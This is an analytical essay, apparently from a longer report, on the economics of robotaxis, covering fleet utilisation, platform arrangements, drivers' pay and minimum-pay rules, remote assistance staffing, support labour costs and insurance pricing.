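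In *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, Freund, Lobel and Zhao modelled robotaxis and human drivers sharing a platform. The platform, the robotaxi supplier and the drivers each had their own interests. Drivers stay only if they get enough rides, so the platform has a reason to withhold rides from idle robotaxis. This risk appeared in every arrangement with human drivers, even when one company owned both the platform and the robotaxis.

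Results were worst when an outside supplier brought its own robotaxis to the platform. They could then fall without limit below those of a single integrated company, presumably because a supplier buys fewer cars if it expects them to sit idle. Freund and colleagues propose that the platform commit in advance to a level of use for the supplier's cars. With such commitments, the open platform became more efficient than either a robotaxi-only service or a platform that leased its robotaxis.

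In the sequel by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, profit was the same whether the platform gave rides to drivers first, to robotaxis first or to both in proportion to their numbers. Whenever the platform used both, the most profitable fleet had no idle vehicles. A platform cannot keep every vehicle busy for long in a city with a rush hour, so the warning about idle robotaxis is probably the better guide to a real contract.

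### How busy Waymo's cars are

The best public data come from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services in the state. Operators must report their miles, trips and waiting time every quarter, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*. The public versions of Waymo's reports omit the parts it claims are confidential. Outsiders can see monthly totals, but not how many cars are idle at 3 a.m.

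*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed about 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. Passengers were aboard for 36% of the miles in the first month of commercial service. That share rose as the service grew, then levelled off at 55 to 57% from the middle of 2025. Over the whole period it was 53.6%.

The average empty distance per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8. Much of that improvement did not show up in the overall share of miles driven empty, because empty driving while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. In the second quarter of 2026, cars drove 26% of all miles while waiting or repositioning and 15% on the way to a pickup, according to monthly totals that the website Platform Aeronaut compiles from the filings. Nearly two-thirds of the empty miles were therefore driven without a passenger to pick up. An operator could avoid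 some of those miles by parking the cars, if it could find spaces near its riders.

Human-driven taxis also drive empty miles. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft cars drive more than 40% of their miles without a paying passenger. Waymo's share was about the same in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly seven percentage points higher in the third, according to Hubbard's figures.

The wait between trips has fallen more steadily. It averaged about 18 minutes at the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period. Based on the totals for the second quarter of 2026, it was a little under 17 minutes.

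These figures allow a rough estimate of utilisation, the share of a vehicle's available hours spent carrying paying passengers. In August 2025, Waymo had around 800 cars in San Francisco and 500 in Los Angeles, according to Truslow and Higgins. Dividing that month's state totals by 1,300 cars gives the following for each car on an average day:

| Per car per day, August 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Trips | 22 |
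| Miles with a passenger | 79 |
| All miles | 138 |
| Hours waiting between trips | 6.4 |

At an assumed average speed of 15 miles an hour, each car carried passengers for 5.2 hours a day, or 22% of the full 24 hours. That was about 45% of the time it spent either carrying someone or waiting for the next trip. With those hours alone, the car would have passed the 3.3-hour test but fallen short of the 8.1 hours in the harshest case for a Jaguar. The hours in the rule also include some waiting, since a platform's drivers wait between rides too.

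Uber drivers completed an average of 15 trips a day and Lyft drivers 17, in four to five hours of work, according to CPUC data from September 2019 to August 2020. That is more than three trips an hour, while Waymo's cars completed fewer than two an hour in service. The comparison is loose because the pandemic covers part of that period, but it fits the idea that drivers choose to work the busy hours.

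### Uber's argument for a shared network

Uber claims that robotaxis on its platform make 30% more trips a day than those on an operator's own app. It argues that a platform that also has human drivers can keep a small robotaxi fleet busy with the requests that suit it and give them the rest.

Extra trips reduce the capital charge per paid mile most when a car would otherwise become obsolete before it wore out. In that case, 30% more trips of the same kind reduce the charge by 23%. The reduction is much smaller for a car that already drives 60,000 miles a year, because the extra driving shortens its life.

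Some evidence suggests that driverless taxis make more trips when passengers book them through Uber. Truslow and Higgins compared ride counts in four cities for June 2025. Waymo's cars in Austin, where passengers book through Uber, each made about 36 trips a day. Those in Phoenix made 23, and those in San Francisco and Los Angeles made 17 to 18.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. It divides California's June rides by its August fleets, which may have been larger, and Waymo suspended its Los Angeles service for part of June. The state totals for August give 22 trips per car. The Austin fleet size of about 100 cars is a round figure. Data from one small fleet in one city also can't separate the effect of the app from that of the city.

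A fleet can always raise its trips per car by running too few cars, but its passengers then wait longer. In February 2026, Waymo's riders in Austin waited about 30% longer than riders with Uber's human drivers, and their trips took 45% longer. Tesla's riders in the city, who use Tesla's own app, waited 120% longer.

Uber has a commercial interest in the argument because it earns a share of each fare on its platform and needs robotaxi developers to use it. Lyft, which offers a similar service, funded Truslow and Higgins's research, although the Eno Center kept editorial control.

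Standalone operators keep the whole fare. If a developer joined a platform that took 25%, and made 30% more trips at the same fares, it would receive 97.5% of its former revenue and have 30% more driving to pay for. With that increase in trips, any commission above about 23% would leave it with less revenue than before. It would save what it now spends on its own app and marketing, but lose its direct relationship with riders and some control over fares.

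A standalone app can attract plenty of riders. By June 2025, Waymo had about 20.5% of ride-hailing trips within its San Francisco service area, where it uses its own app. A shared platform looks more useful to a company entering a city, when its fleet is too small to offer short waits everywhere, than to one with a large fleet in an established market. Waymo also uses its own app in Los Angeles, but it uses Uber's in Austin and Atlanta.

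### Ways to fill the idle hours

Once an operator has bought a car for the peak, it gains from any other work that earns more than its expenses. The illustrative robotaxi on a two-hour peak is $11,805 a year short. If off-peak work brought in $5 an hour after expenses, the car would need about 6.5 hours of that work a day to make up the shortfall.

Robotaxis could deliver parcels or groceries while commuters are at work, and Freund and colleagues list delivery alongside ride-hailing as a business that could keep costly self-driving vehicles busy. But a robotaxi can't carry a parcel to the door as a driver normally does, so the recipient has to come out to the car or the operator has to pay someone to ride along, which brings back the labour cost. Restaurant meals are also a poor match, because people order dinner around the evening rush. Delivery may fill some of the quiet hours, but there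 is little evidence yet that it can pay for much of a fleet.

Lower off-peak fares need no new equipment. With expenses of 40 cents a mile before the capital charge, and 60% of miles paid, each paid mile costs 67 cents. A quiet-hour fare of $1 a mile would leave 33 cents towards the capital cost of the car. Waymo already varies its fares in San Francisco. Truslow and Higgins found that it was cheaper than human drivers in the early morning and that its premium over Uber and Lyft was largest in the rush hours.

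Uber's surge pricing brings out more drivers, but a robotaxi-only app with a fixed fleet can't add cars by raising its peak fares. The higher fares only lead some riders to travel later or choose another service, and increase revenue from those who still ride.

An operator that covers less of the peak avoids buying the least productive cars. How much of the peak it should cover depends on what happens to the riders it turns away. If a human driver on the same platform takes them, the operator gives up only the saving in the rule above. If the riders switch to a competitor, it loses the whole fare and perhaps the customer, so it has reason to buy more cars.

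In one model of the second kind, the most profitable fleet is nearly large enough to meet peak demand. Platform Aeronaut's *AV Rideshare Fleet Sizing* estimates that about 319,000 robotaxis would earn the greatest total profit in the 20 largest American metropolitan areas and meet 98 to 99% of demand. It concludes that human drivers matter mostly while fleets are growing. The result depends on much lower fares outside the peak, and riders may not respond to them as strongly as the model assumes.

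The two views differ less than they seem to, because the busiest hours account for only a small share of the year's rides. In the earlier example, 600 robotaxis do 90% of the work in a city that needs 1,000 cars at its peak. An operator could meet 98% of demand and still leave the busiest hour to others.

A commenter on the newsletter Changing Lanes argues for running enough cars to meet peak demand and letting the spare ones circulate, which could cut an eight-minute wait to four. But circulating cars would add to the operator's empty miles. They also add to traffic, and the commenter expects other road users to complain until cities limit the number of robotaxis.

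Operators could instead use their older cars for the peaks. A car that works two hours a day at 20 miles an hour drives only 14,600 miles a year, so it wears out slowly. If the illustrative robotaxi lasted ten years, its annual charge would fall to $17,884, and at a saving of $25 an hour it would need to work just under two hours a day to cover that. Lasting that long depends on the developer supporting the car's old computers for the whole period, which no robotaxi company has yet done.

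### When one fault stops many cars

A robotaxi fleet shares its software, and often its sensors and permits, so a single fault or official order can affect the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers' cars break down one at a time.

Suppose each of 4,000 robotaxis is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. About 40 are missing on a typical day, and the rest can take most of their passengers. If a shared fault causes the same lost time, all 4,000 stop together for nearly four days a year. The wasted capital charge is the same either way, but in a shared shutdown the operator also loses every fare for those days. At the illustrative price, the capital charge for the fleet is about $330,000 a day, and the operator must still pay most depot and support staff.

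Waymo had a partial stoppage of this kind in November 2026. Fortune reported that several of its cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway, and that one had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, the cars were still working on city streets.

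The pause could still raise the cost of each ride. Abdelhalim links the growth in passenger miles per trip since mid-2025 partly to freeway service. A robotaxi that must avoid freeways loses some long trips and takes longer on others. If the illustrative car lost 10% of its paid miles, its capital charge would rise from 83 to 93 cents per paid mile.

Waymo also issued two safety recalls that month, and Carscoops reported at the end of November that one of them still had no fix. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and does not always take the vehicle off the road. When new software can fix the defect, the operator may send it to the whole fleet quickly, which is easier than asking thousands of drivers to visit a garage. Until engineers find a fix, the operator may have to limit where or when every affected car drives, which reduces its earnings from all of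 them.

Local events can also disrupt service. When Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles during civil unrest in June 2025, its trips in California fell by a third from the month before. Some of its cars also stopped in the road during a power cut in San Francisco. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand.

Spare robotaxis offer little protection against a software fault, because they run the same software as the rest of the fleet. A platform that uses both robotaxis and human drivers can raise pay to attract more drivers during such a fault, if enough of them still find the work worthwhile the rest of the year.

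## Drivers' pay and the staff who replace them

The illustrative driver's pay of $25 an hour comes to $1.25 a mile, or $2.08 per paid mile. An operator that removes the driver can save at most this amount, and it still has to pay people to help, clean, charge and rescue its cars.

Slow traffic makes a driver more expensive per mile, so removing the driver saves more in a congested city. *Integrated Multi-Modal Transit Network Design via Dynamic Line Generation* (2026), a paper on planning buses and taxis together, divides a wage of $16.67 an hour by 12 miles an hour to get $1.39 a mile. The illustrative driver earns 50% more per hour, or $25, but costs less per mile because the car moves faster. At 12 miles an hour, that driver would cost $2.08 a mile and $3.47 per paid mile.

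### What drivers earn

HR&Advisors' *Rideshare Driver Earnings Benchmarking Study* (2025) estimated what Uber drivers earned in three American cities in 2024:

| City | Hourly earnings before car costs | Car costs per hour | Hourly earnings after car costs | Local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $29.35 | $6.34 | $23.01 | $16.20 |
| Philadelphia | $27.83 | $6.54 | $21.29 | $7.25 |
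| Portland | $29.08 | $7.26 | $21.82 | $15.95 |

The example wage of $25 an hour is therefore a little low for a large American city. At $29 an hour, the driver would cost $2.42 per paid mile.

Estimates of drivers' pay after car costs depend on which costs are included. HR&A Advisors included only the extra costs of driving for Uber, which came to 33 to 35 cents a mile. New York's regulator, the NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission, uses 85 cents a mile, even after allowing for the car's resale value (*TLC Proposed Further Amendment of Rules re Minimum Pay*, 2025). The transit planning paper puts the average cost of owning and running a new car at 82 cents a mile.

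At a cost of 82 cents a mile, the Chicago driver would keep only about $13.60 an hour, less than the city's minimum wage. That cost is probably too high for someone who drives full time and so spreads the car's fixed costs over many miles, but 33 cents is too low for someone who bought the car for work.

Researchers have struggled to measure what drivers earn after expenses. In 2018 Stephen Zoepf of MIT estimated that the median driver made a profit of $3.37 an hour. Uber objected to his assumption about revenue, and Fortune (2018) reported that Zoepf acknowledged another method raised the median to $10. He asked Uber to help produce a public estimate of driver profit after the cost of the car. The Economic Policy Institute noted that some pay studies fail to deduct Uber's commission or the cost of benefits that drivers must buy for themselves.

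Individual drivers' accounts vary as widely. Business Insider checked the 2025 earnings of 12 gig workers, and The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* summarised their experiences. An Uber driver in Phoenix took in $65,000 and kept about $40,000. A Lyft driver in Denver said he made about $14 an hour after expenses, less than half the $30 or more he said the company advertised. Twelve people are too few to establish an average.

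#### The platform's share

The passenger also pays the platform. Uber collected about $2 billion a year in New York fares and kept about $375 million, or 19%, according to a report by the labour economists Parrott and Reich cited in *Regulating TNCs* (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019). At that rate, a platform would have to charge $2.56 per paid mile to give the illustrative driver $2.08.

If drivers receive 81% of the fare and spend 22% of their share on the car, the proportion spent in Chicago, they take home about 63% of what passengers pay. This estimate is within The Economist's range of 50 to 70% for the cost of human drivers, although it combines old New York fares with newer Chicago expenses.

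Parrott and Reich estimated that Uber's New York commissions were about six times its variable operating costs. If that is still roughly true, Uber could respond to cheap robotaxis by taking a smaller share of fares, without reducing drivers' pay.

### Minimum pay rules

In December 2018 New York became the first American city to set a minimum for ride-hailing drivers' pay. The rule aimed to give drivers $27.86 an hour before expenses and $17.22 after, according to Li and colleagues. The city treated the $17.22 as equivalent to a $15 minimum wage, because drivers pay extra payroll taxes and get no paid leave.

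The rule sets a minimum for each trip:

Minimum pay = (mileage rate × miles + time rate × minutes) ÷ share of working time with a passenger

Dividing pay by the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers makes the platform pay for waiting time too. If drivers carry passengers for half their working time, the platform must pay double for that half. Under the original rates, drivers earned at least $23 for a 30-minute, 7.5-mile ride, which implies that they had passengers 58% of the time.

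The city's current published rates already include waiting time. The commission raised them by 3.36% in March 2026, in line with consumer prices, according to its notice, *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). Uber lists the new rates as $1.283 a mile and $0.681 a minute. The same 30-minute ride now pays at least $30.05, or $4.01 per paid mile, nearly twice the illustrative driver's $2.08.

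Those rates give a driver about $35 an hour if passengers are aboard 58% of the time. The median driver grossed roughly $1,100 to $1,400 a week between February 2025 and January 2026, according to the NYC Taxi & Limousine Commission (2026). Earning that at $35 an hour would take 31 to 40 hours a week.

In Massachusetts, Uber and Lyft agreed in 2024 to pay drivers at least $32.50 an hour (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Reaches Nation-Leading Settlement with Uber and Lyft*, 2024). California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, guarantees drivers 120% of the local minimum wage plus a payment per mile, originally 30 cents. Both guarantees cover only the time between accepting a ride and dropping off the passenger.

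In Massachusetts, a driver who spends 70% of the shift on accepted rides would be guaranteed $22.75 for each hour at work. In California, the same driver would be guaranteed about $18.40, based on the 2026 minimum wage of $16.90, the original mileage rate and 20 miles driven for each hour spent on rides. Neither rule would raise the pay of the illustrative driver, who already earns $25.

Raising drivers' minimum pay does not have to raise fares by the same amount. In Li and colleagues' model, riders consider the fare and the wait, while drivers compare their pay with other jobs. A dominant platform keeps pay low even though this attracts fewer drivers. Once a minimum prevents this, the platform does better by recruiting more drivers and attracting riders with shorter waits. In almost every case Li and colleagues tried, drivers and passengers both gained and the platform's profit fell. Parrott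 and Reich were less optimistic about passengers, and expected drivers' earnings in New York to rise by 22.5%, fares by less than 5%, and waits by 12 to 15 seconds.

### Why drivers accept low pay

A driver's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will choose to drive. It has to cover the value they put on an hour of their time and the car costs they take into account.

Suppose a driver values an hour of their time at $15 and spends $4 an hour on fuel and repairs. The car's capital charge, at 22 cents a mile, adds about $4.40. A driver who counts everything needs $23.40 an hour, while one who ignores the capital charge will work for $19. That difference is equivalent to 37 cents per paid mile.

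Some drivers may accept lower pay because the hours are flexible. Most drivers work well under full-time hours and for only part of the year, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Someone who fits driving around a job or childcare may have no other way to earn money in those hours.

Part-time drivers provide a disproportionately small share of the rides. When Parrott and Reich studied New York's drivers, more than 60% worked full time, and these full-time drivers provided 80% of the rides. Flexible hours probably matter less to them. New York requires a special licence for the car, which discourages casual driving, so flexibility may matter more in other cities.

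Many drivers already own a car, and those who would pay for insurance and parking anyway are right to leave those costs out when deciding whether to drive for another hour. That supports using a cost close to the 33 to 35 cents a mile in HR&A's estimates. The argument is weaker for full-time drivers, who may have chosen a newer or larger car for the work and will have to replace it sooner.

Drivers may also underestimate depreciation, because they pay for fuel every few days but discover the lost resale value only when they sell the car, perhaps years later. The dispute over Zoepf's estimate shows that even specialists find driver profit hard to calculate. But the drivers in Denver and Phoenix had worked out their earnings after expenses and knew that these were well below the headline rate. Many drivers leave within months, which could equally mean that they discover the true cost or that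 they only wanted temporary work.

Ride-hailing costs less to provide when drivers work in their spare time and use cars that would otherwise sit idle. When drivers underestimate depreciation, they accept lower fares, but the cost doesn't fall and they bear the loss. A robotaxi operator has to compete with the low fare in either case, as long as new drivers replace those who leave.

### What remote assistance costs

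A driver also does jobs that passengers hardly notice, such as refuelling the car and discouraging misuse. The operator of a driverless taxi needs staff for these jobs as well as for remote assistance.

The cost of any group of support workers is:

Labour cost per mile = hourly pay ÷ cars per worker ÷ miles per hour

The table uses pay of $30 an hour and the illustrative speed of 20 miles an hour.

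| Cars per worker | Cost per mile | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| 10 | $0.15 | $0.25 |
| 20 | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| 40 | $0.04 | $0.06 |

Most of the savings come from the first few cars added per worker. Going from one car per worker to three saves $1.00 a mile, while going from 20 to 40 saves less than 4 cents.

A safety monitor who rides in the car (top row) costs more than the $1.25 a mile that the illustrative driver receives, and the driver's pay includes the use of a car. At these wages, a service that needs a monitor on every trip is therefore bound to cost more than ride-hailing. Even operators with driverless services employ people at the wheel for testing. Waymo's list of local jobs, for example, includes professional drivers who validate its technology.

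#### Advising a car and driving it

One person can support many cars if they give advice only when a car sends a request. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo wrote that an agent typically spends seconds on a request, then returns to a pool to wait for one from another vehicle. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. For harder ones, the agent might suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car can reject the suggestion. Waymo says the car resolves most requests itself before an agent replies.

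Remote driving would need one person's full attention for each moving car. Tesla allows it only as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour, to move a car stuck somewhere awkward. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) estimated that one person could supervise between 18 and 66 cars if every motorway merge in the United States had to be watched. Merging is only one part of a journey, so each person could supervise fewer cars in a service that needs someone to watch the whole trip. If staff instead respond to requests for help from the cars, the number depends on how frequent those requests are.

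#### Waymo's 70 agents

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven American operators about their remote staff. He then accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency", according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Waymo refused to disclose its ratio of remote assistance agents to vehicles but released enough figures to calculate it. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, and the fleet of 3,000 vehicles drove more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 vehicles. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour supports about 340 miles of driving. At $30 an hour, remote assistance costs 9 cents a mile, or 15 cents per paid mile.

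The formula gives only 3.5 cents for 43 cars per worker at 20 miles an hour. The figures differ because not all of Waymo's cars are driving at once. Each car averages about 8 miles an hour over the whole week, while the agents are on duty day and night.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where pay is lower. Assuming they cost $8 an hour, the average hourly cost of an agent falls to $19, or less than 6 cents a mile. Requiring all remote staff to work in the United States would then add about 3 cents a mile. Markey's objections to overseas agents concern safety, privacy and national security, and meeting them would have little effect on the fare.

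Remote assistance is therefore a small cost for Waymo, even if the pay assumption is too low. If workers were paid $60 an hour, it would still cost only 18 cents a mile. Waymo says software improvements have reduced requests per mile. The rate at which its California cars stopped for help did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, though two quarters are too few to show a trend.

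#### Other operators

In its reply to Markey, Tesla did not say how many remote staff it has, so nobody outside the company can calculate its ratio. The staff are all Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto. They typically spend 7.5 hours of each shift at their desks and work at most five days in a row. Someone who works five such shifts a week covers 37.5 of its 168 hours, so Tesla needs about 4.5 employees to keep one desk occupied around the clock.

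Staff at Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week (Aurora, 2026). That averages 42 hours a week, so four employees can cover one desk around the clock. A company that reports its total remote staff will therefore seem to have about four times as many workers per car as one that reports only those on duty.

Cruise's operation had 1.5 workers per car before it closed. If those were full-time employees at $30 an hour, they cost $90,000 a year for each car, or $1.50 a mile at 60,000 miles a year, which is more than the illustrative driver costs. However, Cruise's figure covered operations staff in general, while Waymo's 70 are only its remote agents, so comparing the two figures overstates Waymo's lead.

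Baidu and Pony.ai did not receive Markey's letter, which went only to companies operating in the United States. Their ratios of workers to cars affect their costs less if Chinese pay is much lower. At $6 an hour, for example, one worker for every three cars would cost 10 cents a mile, less than one worker for every ten cars at $30 an hour. But lower wages also reduce what an operator saves by removing the driver.

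#### Why larger fleets need fewer agents per car

Requests for help arrive irregularly, so an operator needs more agents than the average workload requires. A common rule in queueing theory is to take the average number of cars that need help at once and add about twice its square root as a reserve.

If each car in service needs help 2% of the time, a fleet of 100 has two cars needing help on average and requires five agents, or one for every 20 cars. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 requires 29 agents, or one for every 34 cars, and in a fleet of 10,000 each agent can cover 44. If agents cost $30 an hour and cars travel 20 miles an hour, growing from 100 to 1,000 cars saves about 3 cents a mile, and growing from 1,000 to 10,000 saves another 1 cent.

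The rule assumes that cars get into difficulty independently of one another. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) examined what happens when requests come in groups, using New York taxi data and Cruise's 2018 reports of how often its cars needed human intervention. It concluded that remote operation could be highly efficient, but grouped requests change how many staff an operator needs.

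A power cut, for example, could stop 300 of the 1,000 cars at the same moment. If each needed five minutes of help, the 29 agents would take about 52 minutes to help them all. The operator can pay for extra agents who are idle on most days or let some cars block the road. In its reply to Markey, Zoox said it would instead reduce the number of robotaxis available if its remote staff became too busy, which saves on wages but loses fares.

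### Cleaning, charging and repairs

Waymo says its remote agents are a small part of the staff who support its fleet. It also relies on mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who prepare cars for passengers, but does not say how many work on each car.

The next table therefore uses assumptions, except for the number of remote agents, which comes from Waymo. Each car drives 60,000 miles a year, 60% of them paid, and the average ride is 3.6 miles, as it was for Waymo in California in August 2025.

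| Work | Assumption | Cost per mile | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Waymo's February 2026 staffing, $30 an hour | $0.09 | $0.15 |
| Cleaning and charging | 30 minutes a day at $25 an hour | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Inspection and repair | 1 hour per 1,000 miles at $40 an hour | $0.04 | $0.07 |
| Customer support | 6 minutes on one ride in 20, at $25 an hour | $0.02 | $0.03 |
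| Roadside recovery | 2 hours per 10,000 miles at $30 an hour | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Total | | $0.23 | $0.39 |

The totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding.

Cleaning matters almost as much as remote assistance and is harder to spread over more cars, because software can reduce requests for help but someone still has to remove the rubbish. If cleaning and charging took an hour a day, the cost would double to 15 cents a mile. A human driver does this work without separate pay, often between rides.

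Replacing a driver who costs $1.25 a mile with staff who cost 23 cents leaves $1.02 a mile for everything else. The capital charge on the $120,000 robotaxi is 50 cents, which leaves 52 cents for electricity, parts, insurance and overhead. If each remote worker could support only three cars, remote support alone would cost 50 cents a mile and only 11 cents would remain. At that ratio, the robotaxi would almost certainly cost more than the driver.

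Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, made the most detailed count of these jobs. They observed working robotaxi services, interviewed 27 specialists in operations and regulation, and built cost models of a robotaxi service and a traditional taxi company. Labour remained a significant cost for the robotaxis, but their operating costs were lower than the taxis'. Costs rose sharply when each worker supported few vehicles. Companies did not have to grow very large to avoid this, which fits the queueing example.

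They also estimated that a switch from taxis to robotaxis would eliminate 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, and that the remaining jobs would pay more on average. An earlier paper by Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, had emphasised that automation transforms the operator's role instead of eliminating it, but the later estimates imply that it also reduces the number of jobs.

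The job losses provide a rough check on the 23 cents. If 24% to 43% of the jobs remained, and each cost as much per mile of service as the illustrative driver, staff would cost 30 to 54 cents a mile. The table's figure may therefore be too low, but even 54 cents is less than half of the driver's $1.25.

McKinsey's $4.14 a mile for local operations is far higher than either figure, but it includes the cost of entering a new city. An operator can spend that much per mile before it has enough vehicles to spread the cost across.

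### Nunes and Hernandez's argument

Nunes and Hernandez disputed General Motors' forecast of cheap robotaxis. They argued that supervision and driving without passengers would keep costs high even if the technology worked. Nunes summed this up as "Driverless does not mean humanless", which the R Street Institute's *The true flaw of driverless cars isn’t the tech* quoted.

Their model used the costs of existing taxi companies in San Francisco to estimate what would happen if a robotaxi replaced the driver. It deliberately favored the robotaxi by assuming a car price of only $15,000. *MIT Paper Tackles The Challenging Economics Of Autonomous Taxis* (Niedermeyer, 2019) lists the other main inputs, including $250,000 for a medallion (the permit a city taxi needs), $9,600 a year for insurance and $211,662 a year for remote oversight. Passengers were aboard for 52% of the miles.

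Nunes and Hernandez (2020), in *Autonomous taxis & public health*, estimated that a robotaxi would cost $1.58 to $6.01 a mile, compared with 72 cents for a privately owned car. They concluded that a robotaxi could match a private car only if it had a paying passenger on every mile, up from 52% of miles, and its operator cut its profit from 27 to 17 cents a mile. The first change would reduce the $1.58 to 82 cents, and the second would bring it to 72. The Washington Examiner's *No cost advantage for robotaxis* gave the cost of ownership as $1.61 a mile, but 72 cents fits the rest of the study better.

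The alternative was to share rides. The average number of people in the car would have to rise from 1.67 to 2.2, or to 2.92 if passengers needed a discount to share with strangers.

Remote oversight accounts for much of the cost at small fleet sizes. The $211,662 a year for oversight is about $24 an hour, which would pay for one worker at a time around the clock. That would come to $3.53 a mile for one car driving 60,000 miles a year, or 35 cents a mile if ten such cars shared the cost. Niedermeyer reported that economies of scale in the model ran out at about ten cars.

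Some of the inputs now look too high and others too low:

| Assumption | Nunes and Hernandez | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $15,000 | $75,000 to $200,000 for estimates of Waymo's cars, $29,990 for a Cybercab |
| Taxi medallion | $250,000 | Waymo operates under state permits |
| Remote oversight per car | $21,166 a year with ten cars | About $6,100 a year for Waymo at $30 an hour |
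| Share of miles paid | 52% | 59% and 52% for Waymo in California in two successive quarters |

At 8% interest over five years, a $75,000 car costs 25 cents a mile more than a $15,000 one. Waymo's cheaper supervision saves the same amount. Without a medallion, the operator also saves at least 33 cents a mile in interest, based on $250,000 at 8%. But if the car costs $200,000, the higher capital charge is more than both savings combined.

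Their assumption about the share of miles driven empty has proved the most accurate. They took it from ordinary taxis, and Waymo's share in the third quarter of 2026 was almost identical, despite years of work on dispatching. But they gave far too little weight to one worker's ability to support dozens of cars.

Nunes's published study compares robotaxis with private cars, although R Street's article says it found that robotaxis could not compete with the gig economy on price. The study's lowest estimate for robotaxis, $1.58 a mile, is already below the $2.08 per paid mile that the illustrative ride-hailing driver receives.

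## How a taxi's insurance premium is set

The illustrative robotaxi's support staff and capital charge together cost 52 cents a mile less than the human driver's pay. Its insurance has to come out of that 52 cents if the robotaxi is to cost no more than the driver.

An insurer starts with claim frequency, the number of claims per mile, and claim severity, the average cost of a claim:

Expected losses per mile = claim frequency × claim severity

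Premium per mile = expected losses + expenses + margin for uncertainty + profit

Suppose a taxi has five claims per million miles, averaging $20,000 each. Expected losses are then 10 cents a mile. The insurer might add 3 cents for selling the policy and handling claims, 1.5 cents in case its estimates are too low, and 0.5 cents for profit. The premium is then 15 cents a mile, which is $9,000 over 60,000 miles, or 25 cents per paid mile. These figures are assumed, but the annual premium is close to the $9,600 that Nunes and Hernandez used in their San Francisco model.

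The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects self-driving cars to halve insurance costs, according to *Goldman Sachs predicts autonomous cars will slash insurance costs by 50%* (Rogelberg, 2025). That would save 12.5 cents per paid mile in the example. Fewer crashes would not guarantee this saving, because a robotaxi with half as many claims, each costing twice as much, has the same expected losses.

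An insurer adds a larger margin for uncertainty when it has little claims experience. *Regulating Robotaxis*, by the law professors Smith and Wansley, gives the American average as about 1.33 fatal collisions per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026, a distance over which average traffic would have two or three fatal collisions. With so few expected, an insurer can't tell from Waymo's record how often the most expensive claims will occur.

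### The covers a taxi needs

A taxi needs several kinds of cover, and each has its own frequency and severity.

| Cover | What it pays for | Who buys it for a ride-hailing car | Who buys it for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to other people for which the vehicle is responsible | Mostly the platform during a ride | The operator, the developer or both |
| Vehicle damage | Repair or replacement of the taxi | The driver, if anyone | The operator or its fleet partner |
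| Medical payments | Treatment for the taxi's own passengers | Optional | Waymo buys it for its riders |
| Uninsured-motorist | Injuries to the taxi's occupants when the driver at fault has too little insurance or none | The platform, in California | The operator, if the law requires it or it chooses to |

Ride-hailing drivers may have no cover for damage to their own cars while they are logged on to the app. Section 5432 of the California Public Utilities Code requires platforms to warn drivers that their personal policy won't pay for this damage. A driver who does not buy extra cover may have to pay for a wrecked car out of earnings. That risk is part of the cost of ride-hailing, though it is not included in any premium.

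Waymo buys medical payments cover from an outside insurer. This cover pays riders' reasonable medical expenses for up to three years after an accident. Riders pay no deductible, which is the first part of a bill that a policyholder often has to cover.

### How the law sets part of the price

A policy's limit is the most the insurer will pay for a claim or an incident. A higher limit raises claim severity, because the insurer pays more of the largest claims, but it does not make taxis crash more often.

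Section 5433 of the California Public Utilities Code requires $1 million of liability cover for ride-hailing from the moment a driver accepts a request until the ride ends. The required cover is much lower while the driver waits for a request.

Those rules don't apply to Waymo. As Smith and Wansley explain, California law defines a ride-hailing company as one that connects passengers with drivers who use personal vehicles, and a robotaxi has no driver. The state therefore licenses robotaxi operators as charter-party carriers, a broad category of businesses that carry passengers for pay. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, would keep that classification. Charter-party carriers must have $750,000 of liability cover for a vehicle that seats seven or fewer, according to the CPUC's *Passenger Carrier Frequently Asked Questions*.

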